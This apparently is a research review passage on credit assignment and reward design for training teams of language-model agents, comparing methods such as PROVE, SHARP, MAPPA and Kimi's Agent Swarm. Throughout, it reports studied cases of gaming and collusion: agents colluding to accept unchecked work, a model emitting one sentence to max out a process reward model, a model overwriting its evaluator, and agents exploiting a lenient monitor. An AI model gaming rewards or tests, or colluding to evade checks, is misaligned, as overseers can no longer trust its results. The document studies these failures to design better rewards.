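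The penalty λ must exceed about 11 at *p* = 0.87 and 36 at *p* = 0.95, so it must be larger when the agents are more reliable.

PROVE instead bases each verdict's reward on whether the log arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better at every value of *p*. When the agents can send logs, rejecting everything isn't the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on a log earns more. A program, rather than a language model, checks for the log. It cuts the log into 50-character pieces and requires at least 99% of them to appear word for word in the messages.

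A message earns the average of both agents' verdict rewards, and a private note that an agent writes at the end of an episode earns the reward of that agent's next verdict. The steps in which an agent works on its own task earn +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm compares each output with the output at the same point in three other rollouts.

After 192 training interactions of six episodes each, collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes in ten-episode games on new tasks. The share of verdicts that accepted work without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%. Success on the agents' own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. The 95% interval for that difference was −5.2 to +4.0 points.

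The trained model also resisted collusion when its partner was untrained, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. In games where the agents could send complete logs, it still accepted 92.3% of the time after receiving one, about as often as before training. It also often accepted without a complete log in these games, although in many of those cases the log was nearly complete or in a different format.

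One ablation isolates a per-agent score. Luo and colleagues trained a version that gave no reward to the steps in which an agent works on its own task. They compared the versions after four updates, in games of six episodes:

| Training | Collusion | Success on own task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| Without a reward for the agent's own task | 25.0% | 80.8% |
| Full PROVE | 8.3% | 86.7% |

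The reward for an agent's own task raised success by 5.8 points, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 10.0, and reduced collusion. The paper's intervals cover variation between test sequences but not between training runs, and it compares only one run of each version. The ablation also removes all training on the steps where the agent does its own task. The result suggests that a model playing two roles needs some reward for both, but a shared reward that included task success might have worked equally well.

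The baselines are all untrained models, so the case against training on the game reward rests on the calculation of what accepting earns, not on a training run. That calculation is convincing for this game because the game reward leaves out the evidence the developer cares about.

The developer could also improve the reward without separating it by agent, by adding up the evidence-based rewards for all the verdicts and giving both agents the total. Luo and colleagues object that one total per rollout can reinforce bad verdicts. In their example, an agent that never has the log plays three episodes in each of four rollouts, scoring 0 when it rejects and −1 when it accepts. It rejects in the first episode of every rollout, accepts in the second episode of only one rollout, and accepts in the third episode of every rollout. The totals are −1, −2, −1 and −1, so the three rollouts with −1 each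 get an advantage of +0.25 and the other gets −0.75. Three of the four bad verdicts in the third episode therefore receive a positive advantage.

But the four advantages in the third episode sum to zero, so the updates for accepting roughly cancel if the situations are similar. Scoring each verdict separately gives all four an advantage of exactly zero. In the second episode, both methods give the three rejections +0.25 and the acceptance −0.75. Separate scores reduce noise here, but using evidence in the reward is what removes the incentive to collude.

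### SHARP and its tool score

In SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner splits a question into subtasks, workers complete them by searching the web or running Python code, and the planner writes the final answer. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model plays all the roles. Agent *m*'s reward is

$$r_m = 0.9\,R + 0.9\,C_m + 0.1\,T_m$$

where the team reward *R* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. *C* is derived credit, and *T* is a quality proxy. It averages a score for whether each of the agent's tool calls was valid, and it is 0 if the agent made no calls.

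To calculate a worker's credit, the system hides that worker's result, has the planner answer again, and subtracts the new reward from the original one. This measures only the effect of removing that worker from the full team, though the paper presents it as an approximation to the Shapley value.

If *R*₍₋ₘ₎ is the reward without worker *m*, the first two parts of the worker's reward add up to 1.8*R* − 0.9*R*₍₋ₘ₎. By the baseline lemma, the subtracted term doesn't change the average update, so before group normalisation these two parts push the worker in the same direction as the team reward. Only the tool score can change the worker's goal. If it runs from 0 to 1, a perfect tool score is worth as much to the worker as about 5.6 percentage points of team success, since 0.1/1.8 is 0.056. The tool score also gives the worker a small reason to make valid tool calls that the task doesn't need.

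The planner's credit is a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. Although it is computed only from team rewards, it is not the team reward minus a baseline that leaves the training objective unchanged. The planner gets credit for a correct answer if it needed at least one of its workers, and none otherwise. So if two planners are right equally often, the one that depends more on its workers gets the higher reward.

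The credit also reproduces mistakes in the answer key. In the paper's example of a harmful worker, the question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed then. Without that report, the planner leaned towards the Democratic-Republicans, so the credit counted the report as harmful.

SHARP compares its method with MATPO, which trains a team using only the shared outcome reward. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, SHARP scored 50.76% and MATPO 47.00%, a difference of about seven or eight of the test's 200 questions. SHARP's lead was 2.05 points on GAIA-text, 1.03 on WebWalkerQA and 0.19 on FRAMES.

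The ablations test the derived credit. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00% without it, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only, and 50.76% with both. SHARP's gain over MATPO is some evidence for the combination, and the ablations suggest that the gain comes mainly from derived credit. No ablation removes only the tool score, so they provide no evidence that it was necessary.

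Calculating the credit also roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. MATPO could have used that time for more rollouts. After training, hiding a worker's results didn't change the reward for about 83% of workers, so much of the extra work produced no signal.

### MAPPA and the coach

*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) presents MAPPA, a method in which a larger language model, called a coach, rates every action from 0 to 10. The coach sees the agent's role, what the agent had read, what it did, and any output or error messages from its tools. If one agent can't open a file because an earlier agent never saved it, the coach is supposed to give the low rating to the earlier agent.

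The coach also learns the correct answer or the measured result when it rates the last action of the last agent. MAPPA then adds up the ratings from each action to the end of the run. With ratings *q* rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and leaving out a small penalty for drifting away from the original model, the return for action *t* is

$$A_t = \sum_{\tau \ge t} q_\tau$$

Earlier agents therefore receive part of their reward from the final result, although only through the coach's rating of it.

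The algorithm compares these sums across all agents and tasks in a batch, which adds some noise. If each of three agents acts once and gets a rating of 7, their sums are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.7. Relative to the mean of 1.4, the first agent gets +0.7 and the last gets −0.7 for equally good work. When the number of actions is fixed, this offset doesn't depend on what the agent writes, so it doesn't bias the average update.

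When agents can choose how many actions to take, summing the ratings can favour longer runs. Five mediocre actions rated 5 each add 2.5 to the return, while two excellent ones rated 9 each add 1.8. Turn limits reduce this incentive but don't remove it.

Li, Ren and Yan first tested MAPPA on competition mathematics, in a system called MathChat. A Problem Solver drafts the reasoning, a Code Executor can write and run Python, and a Verifier gives the final answer. The agents start as copies of the same model and train separately on 512 AIME problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coach. The tests used 32 AMC problems and 30 AIME problems, with four attempts at each.

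| Model | AMC, untrained | AMC, best | AIME, untrained | AIME, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.1% | 85.9% | 49.2% | 66.7% |

The largest gain, 17.5 points on AIME, equals about five of the 30 problems. The researchers tested the models on the same problems every four training steps and reported the peak results. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the improvement.

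Each response also had a limit of 4,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. During training, the responses of all three Qwen3 agents became shorter, and the Code Executor used its tools successfully more often. Part of the gain may therefore come from finishing within the limit, as with C3, and the agents could have learned that from a team reward too.

The second test was DSBench, a set of data-science tasks with no single answer key for the intermediate work. A Data Engineer prepares the data, a Modeler trains a predictive model, and an Analyst produces the predictions. They pass files to one another, so a missing or badly prepared file can make a later agent fail. The team consisted of three copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained on 64 tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the coach.

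The team performed best after 11 passes through the training tasks, when its success rate on six held-out tasks was 16.7 percentage points higher than before training. The reported percentages are consistent with four attempts per task, which would mean that successes rose from 12 to 16 out of 24. Average accuracy on classification tasks was 28.8% higher than before training, and average error on tasks that predict a number was 41.4% lower. Both measures take failed attempts into account. With longer training, the gain in classification success disappeared.

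The case for a judged score is stronger on DSBench than on MathChat. A DSBench run takes up to ten actions and often fails, and error messages can reveal which agent caused the failure. A reward based only on the final predictions would leave out much of this information. But the main results on both tasks compare trained teams with untrained ones, so they show that teams can improve with a coach's ratings but not whether those ratings work better than a team reward. A useful control would keep the same agents, training tasks and number of rollouts, and replace the ratings with the measured result of each run.

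### Ratings from the agents themselves

In SEPO, a method by Li and colleagues, agents rate themselves and each other, and these ratings can change the reward only within a fixed limit.

The size of that limit determines how much harm bad ratings can do. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and ratings can add or subtract at most *b*. A right answer with the worst possible rating earns 1 − *b*, and a wrong one with the best possible rating earns *b*. If *b* is less than one half, every right answer earns more than every wrong one, even if the agents always praise each other. But when all of a group's answers are wrong, the ratings alone determine the update, whatever the limit.

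## When the quality signal is noisy, missing or gamed

MAPPA uses a larger model as a coach that rates every action. The trained team lost part of its gain on data-science tasks when training continued. After 11 passes through the training tasks, it succeeded in 56.2% of its runs on classification tasks, up from 43.8% before training. After 21 passes, the success rate was back at 43.8%. On regression tasks, where the team predicts a number instead of a category, success stayed at 87.5%.

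Li, Ren and Yan looked for the cause in the coach's ratings, which run from 0 to 10, and found that the coach gave all three agents higher average ratings on regression than on classification tasks. The agents' columns show the size of the difference.

| | Data Engineer | Modeler | Analyst | Successful classification runs | Successful regression runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +1.15 | +0.51 | +1.80 | 7 of 16 | 5 of 8 |
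| After 11 passes | +1.40 | +1.06 | +1.17 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 8 |
| After 21 passes | +1.67 | +1.02 | +0.77 | 7 of 16 | 7 of 8 |

They hypothesise that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference and so specialised in regression. The coach rated each action in isolation and had no information that its ratings drove training, so it could not detect or correct the imbalance.

The evidence for this is thin. The held-out set has only six tasks, four of them classification tasks, and the decline amounts to two runs out of 16. Even if the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 18 percentage points, larger than the decline. There was also only one training run.

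It isn't clear how the agents could exploit the preference either, because they can't choose their tasks. If the coach added a point to every rating on a regression task, the extra point would not depend on what the agent wrote, so by the baseline lemma it would add noise without changing the average update. The preference could only affect what the agents learn if it depended on their behaviour, for example if the coach rewarded habits that suit regression even on classification tasks. The higher ratings may also have been deserved, because the team succeeded more often on regression tasks even before training.

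The Data Engineer's ratings are a further reason for concern. Over the first 11 passes, its average rating fell while the team's successes rose from 12 to 16 out of 24. Between the 11th and the 21st pass, its rating rose from 5.09 to 5.60 while successes fell to 14. The Analyst's ratings moved in the same direction as the results, but the coach saw the measured result when it rated the Analyst's last action and did not see it when it rated the Data Engineer. With 24 runs per checkpoint, this pattern could be due to chance, but it would also appear if the coach's ratings of early work were a poor guide to the team's success.

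### How a small bonus can take over

Giving a rating a small weight normally limits the damage it can do. This safeguard fails if the team rewards in a group are all the same and training divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.

Suppose four rollouts all fail, their plans score 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 on a rubric, and the planner's reward is the team reward plus 0.1 times the rubric score.

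| Rollout | Team reward | Rating | Total | Total minus mean | Divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | +0.02 | +1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the numbers in the fifth column would be a tenth as large, but those in the last column would stay the same. The weight λ multiplies both the differences and their spread, so it cancels:

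$$\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar s}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where *s* is the rating, *s̄* its mean and σ its standard deviation in the group.

If the first rollout had succeeded and earned 1, the four advantages would be +1.73, −0.55, −0.59 and −0.59. The second plan's better rating would then raise its advantage only 0.05 above the third plan's, compared with 1.41 when every rollout fails. The rating also determines the advantages when all four rollouts succeed, so training can keep changing plans that already work.

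Wang (2026) proved this cancellation in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* and tested its effects on single agents. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent received 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The agent received a bonus of 0.1 times the improvement in its prediction score since the previous step. Over an episode, these bonuses add up to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

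Eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the division by the standard deviation collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. The title refers to a thought experiment in which an agent that wants to avoid surprises retreats to a dark room. Final success was 1% or lower whether the bonus's weight was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as agents trained without the bonus.

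The advantages in these experiments reached 7 to 9, far more than in the four-rollout example. Wang's training code compares individual steps instead of whole rollouts, so a group contains up to 200 values. The largest possible advantage is about 14 in a group of 200 and below 2 in a group of four.

The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply to the bonus, even though the bonus looks like that kind of shaping. The potential depends on the agent's own predictions, not only on the state of the task. Training also gives each step only its own bonus, so the potentials don't cancel over the episode.

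These experiments involved no teams, and the bonus scored predictions rather than the quality of an agent's work, but the algebra holds for any agent whose reward adds a rating to the team reward. SHARP's tool score, for example, has a weight of only 0.1, but when every answer to a question is wrong and hiding a worker's result changes nothing, it is the only part of that worker's reward that can differ between rollouts.

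Wang finds that a bonus does harm as long as it varies within groups where it dominates the reward. Once every rollout earns the same bonus, it stops affecting the update. A bonus for programs that compile would probably become uniform early in training, but one based on a rating of plans might never do so.

A finer-grained team reward makes ties less common, but that may not be enough to stop the bonus from doing harm. Wang also trained agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop with scores between 0 and 1. The bonus did harm there too, because its variation could be larger than the variation in task scores.

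Fading out the bonus helps only if its weight reaches zero in time. In one run, the agent collapsed even though the weight had dropped to about 0.07 by the time performance started to fall. The only schedule that avoided collapse removed the bonus early, while success was still rising. A simpler remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its spread, as MAGRPO does.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

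Training results support the distinction between random errors and errors that an agent can trigger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

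This tolerance varies between models. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. The formula from Cai and colleagues predicts only slower learning at that error rate, because it scales the update by 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed, since the model doesn't have time to catch up.

Errors that models can exploit do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues, also cited in the review, trained models on arithmetic problems with checks that wrongly accepted any answer containing a trigger. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct check, and stalled at 64.3% when the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this kind of damage, because it earned too little reward to outcompete correct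 answers. The drop in accuracy depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model used it before training.

A systematic error tends to do less harm when the model can't trigger it at will. In one case, unit tests that passed some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a check's errors on outputs from the model being trained, at both the start and the end of training, because a trigger that is rare at first can spread during training.

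Their evidence comes mostly from mathematics and code, and they found no training studies of checks on agents' work over many steps. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Their conclusions are a reason to be careful with ratings in a team, but don't show how often such ratings fail.

### Policies trained on step ratings alone

A process reward model rates each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, so it is the single-model counterpart of a rating for each agent. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 competition problems with these ratings as the only reward. They recorded whether the answers were right but didn't use this in training.

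| Process reward model | Reward after training | Accuracy | What the trained model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Above 0.8 | At most 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 1.0 | 0% | One harmless opening sentence |

The second result occurred because the Qwen process reward model checks for the first wrong step and a solution's reward is the lowest rating of any of its steps. The trained model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so it got the maximum reward.

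To see what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had another language model reword the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain, so much of what the trained model had learned was a style of writing. The other 57% survived rewording, but it need not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero.

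Tests that didn't involve training a model gave some warning of these problems. Tiwari and colleagues searched for text that would raise the ratings of flawed solutions when added to them. Adding 100 tokens of it raised the Skywork model's average rating from 0.237 to 0.954. The Qwen process reward model often still gave high ratings when they paired a solution with an unrelated question. Other results were misleadingly reassuring. Rewording ordinary solutions usually changed the ratings by less than 0.1. The search for added text also failed against the Qwen process reward model, whose average rating fell from 0.658 to 0.437, yet ordinary training reached a rating of 1.0.

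The experiment was an especially hard test of these ratings. The model was too weak to solve most of the problems, so it had little chance to earn reward honestly, and there was no reward for right answers to discourage it from gaming the ratings. A team that usually succeeds would be in a better position, but a team that almost never succeeds needs a rating most. In groups where every rollout fails, adding the team reward doesn't change the update.

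Some evidence suggests that limited use of process ratings can work. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Agrawal and colleagues in which a model rewarded with these ratings learned to game them, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. Using the ratings only when every rollout failed avoided this gaming. Under this rule, the ratings have less influence as successes become more common.

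### When the team reward itself is gamed

A defender of per-agent scores could reply that agents game team rewards too. Gupta and Joshi summarise a case, documented by Wu and colleagues, in which the small model Phi-4-mini was trained on programming problems and could overwrite the program that evaluated its answers. It ended up gaming the evaluation in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. Its early attempts to game the evaluation failed and it returned to ordinary solutions for a while, so an early check could have looked reassuring. The model worked alone, but a coder in a team could overwrite the team's tests in the same way.

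Derived credit would have the same flaw. Suppose a coder changes the test file so that all ten tests pass, and the team scores 1.0. If the coder's other programs for the same plan average 0.4, its derived credit is +0.6. The credit correctly goes to the agent that raised the score, but the agent raised it by cheating. Because derived credit removes the noise caused by teammates, the coder could even learn the trick faster.

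Adding a per-agent score doesn't remove the problem, because the planner's rubric leaves the coder's reward for cheating in place. A score helps only if it checks a requirement that cheating breaks, as PROVE's rule about complete logs did. If the flaw is in the tests, the direct fix is to stop agents from changing them. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, closing such loopholes cut successful exploits of automatic graders from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success. Training a team on per-agent scores also means protecting more graders than training it on a single score.

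### A student project on splitting a gameable reward

In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford University course project, Park tested how the choice of credit affects gaming. Three 8-billion-parameter Llama models discuss a programming problem in a group chat for up to eight turns and submit a program. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model acts as a monitor, reading the conversation and the program and giving a score between 0 and 1. The monitor has no access to the unit tests, and training never uses the test results.

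Park compared three ways to turn the monitor's judgement into rewards for the agents. Under shared reward, every agent gets the monitor's score for the team. Under counterfactual credit, the system replaces one agent's contribution, keeps the others fixed and subtracts the resulting score from the team's original score. In the third version, the monitor grades each agent directly. Park also tested a single agent for comparison.

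The table shows results on 50 new problems after 240 training steps, averaged over five seeds, with standard errors. The gap is the monitor's score minus the share of programs that pass the tests.

| Reward | Programs that pass | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
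| Grade for each agent | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

Park concludes that counterfactual credit nearly eliminates gaming, while a separate grade for each agent makes it worse. The second claim doesn't fit the final figures, in which shared reward and separate grades have the same gap. The gap under counterfactual credit is about 2.6 standard errors smaller than under shared reward, but the difference in programs that pass is only about 1.5 standard errors.

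Theory predicts that correct derived credit would raise the monitor's score just as shared reward does, including by exploiting the monitor's mistakes. Park's counterfactual credit may have avoided this because it was a poor signal for raising that score. Between steps 120 and 240, the share of passing programs stayed at 0.60 while the monitor's score on new problems fell from 0.10 above that share to 0.03 above it. An algorithm that was successfully maximising the score would not normally lower it.

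Some details of the method support this reading. The method keeps the other agents' messages fixed, but in a conversation later messages respond to earlier ones, so the subtracted score depends on what the agent originally wrote. This breaks the condition of the baseline lemma. Park also writes that the credit multiplies the team's advantage. Taken literally, this would reinforce a message that lowered the score whenever the whole rollout was below average, because the credit and the advantage would both be negative and their product positive.

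The counterfactual differences may also have been very small. After training, replacing one agent in a team with its untrained version changed the monitor's score by 0.03 or less on average. If each agent makes so little difference, most of its credit is noise, which would not teach it to game the monitor.

Park's measurements of the monitor are more convincing. The monitor gave failing programs an average score of 0.61, close to the 0.73 it gave passing ones. It gave at least 0.5 to a failing program on 40.5% of tasks, but less than 0.5 to a passing one on only 1.3%. In one case it praised the agents' discussion and peer review although their program failed the tests. A per-agent judge that reads the same conversation could easily make the same mistake. The project covers one pair of models and one kind of task, so it justifies running a larger experiment but not choosing counterfactual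 credit as a defence against gaming.

### Roles that have no ready check

Developers can often find a way to check a coder's or tester's work, as *Stronger-MAS* did. *Stronger-MAS* could also score its planners, but only because a program already had the shortest path or could detect a trapped box, and most planning has no such check.

Reviewers are a partial exception, because a developer can compare their comments with those of human reviewers. But a model can game a reward based on this comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a single model to judge answers and explain its judgements. The researchers first rewarded it for the share of human criticisms that it also made. The model learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its reward and worsened its benchmark results.

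The researchers then switched to a measure that also accounts for unmatched criticisms. Later in training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms, and the reward for its explanations rose while the reward for its final judgements fell. The researchers then instructed the model that compares the criticisms to check for repetition first. This closed a loophole that training had exposed, but developers can't list every loophole in advance.

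Zhang lists similar risks for other kinds of reward in teams of language models:

| What the reward measures | How an agent can raise it without helping |
|---|---|
| The team's result | Contribute nothing and share the credit |
| Each step of the work | Add unnecessary steps |
| Successful tool calls | Make redundant calls |
| A judge's rating of messages | Write longer messages |
| Use of parallel agents | Launch agents that do nothing useful |

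The unhelpful behaviour directly increases the reward in every row except the first, where idleness itself earns no extra reward.

It is reasonable to leave a planner without its own score when no good check on its plans exists. The planner can still learn from the team reward, or from credit assigned by comparing the results of different plans. A developer can score the coder on whether its code compiles without inventing a matching score for the planner.

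### Kimi K2.5 and its frozen sub-agents

Moonshot AI avoided part of this problem by training only one role. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on one of its models, describes Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator divides a complex task into parts and gives them to sub-agents that work at the same time. Moonshot reports using up to 100 sub-agents, far more than any team had in the training comparisons above.

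The sub-agents are copies of the model from fixed points in its earlier training, according to a summary by Prompting Guide, an educational website. Their weights stay frozen while the orchestrator learns. Training treats their outputs as observations from the orchestrator's environment, so it doesn't need to assign them credit. One reason for this design is that a correct answer doesn't show that every sub-agent did well. Freezing the sub-agents also gives the orchestrator a stable team to learn with, although their random choices still add noise to its reward.

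The orchestrator itself has no answer key for dividing up a task. Kimi, in Moonshot's own announcement of the model, gives its reward as

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for launching sub-agents, and the finish term rewards it for the share of sub-agents that complete their assignments. The last term measures success on the whole task.

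The parallel term is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step after another. Suppose an untrained orchestrator solves 60% of tasks alone but only 50% with sub-agents, because it divides the work badly. Rewarding only success would train it to stop using sub-agents before it had learned to use them well. A bonus of 0.2 for launching sub-agents raises the average reward for using them from 0.50 to 0.70, above the 0.60 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising with them.

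If the bonus stayed, however, it could teach the wrong behaviour. Using sub-agents with a success rate of only 45% would still earn 0.65, more than the 0.60 for working alone. The orchestrator could also collect the bonus by launching sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which Zhang calls pseudo-parallelism. The finish term discourages this by rewarding completed assignments, but an orchestrator could get around it by handing out trivial ones.

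Moonshot therefore reduces the weights of both extra terms to zero during training, according to Zhang's account of its public description, so that by the end the orchestrator learns only from success on the task. The terms are temporary proxies that encourage behaviour the orchestrator would rarely discover from the team reward alone, and they disappear before it has much time to exploit them. Wang's results suggest that reaching zero matters if training divides by the group's spread, since even a small remaining weight could decide the update when task scores tie.

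It is unclear how much each part of the design contributes. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not published the schedule for reducing the weights or enough detail about its data and training for others to reproduce the method. Without a run that leaves out the extra terms, the system's performance doesn't show that they were necessary.

Frozen sub-agents, however, can't learn to write reports that suit the orchestrator, and the orchestrator has to work around their weaknesses. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which covers teams that research questions on the web, instead trains the main agent and its sub-agents together on complete runs. It distributes the team's advantage among the sub-agents according to how much their reports contributed. This lets the sub-agents improve, but it brings back the problem Moonshot avoided of working out how much each report contributed.
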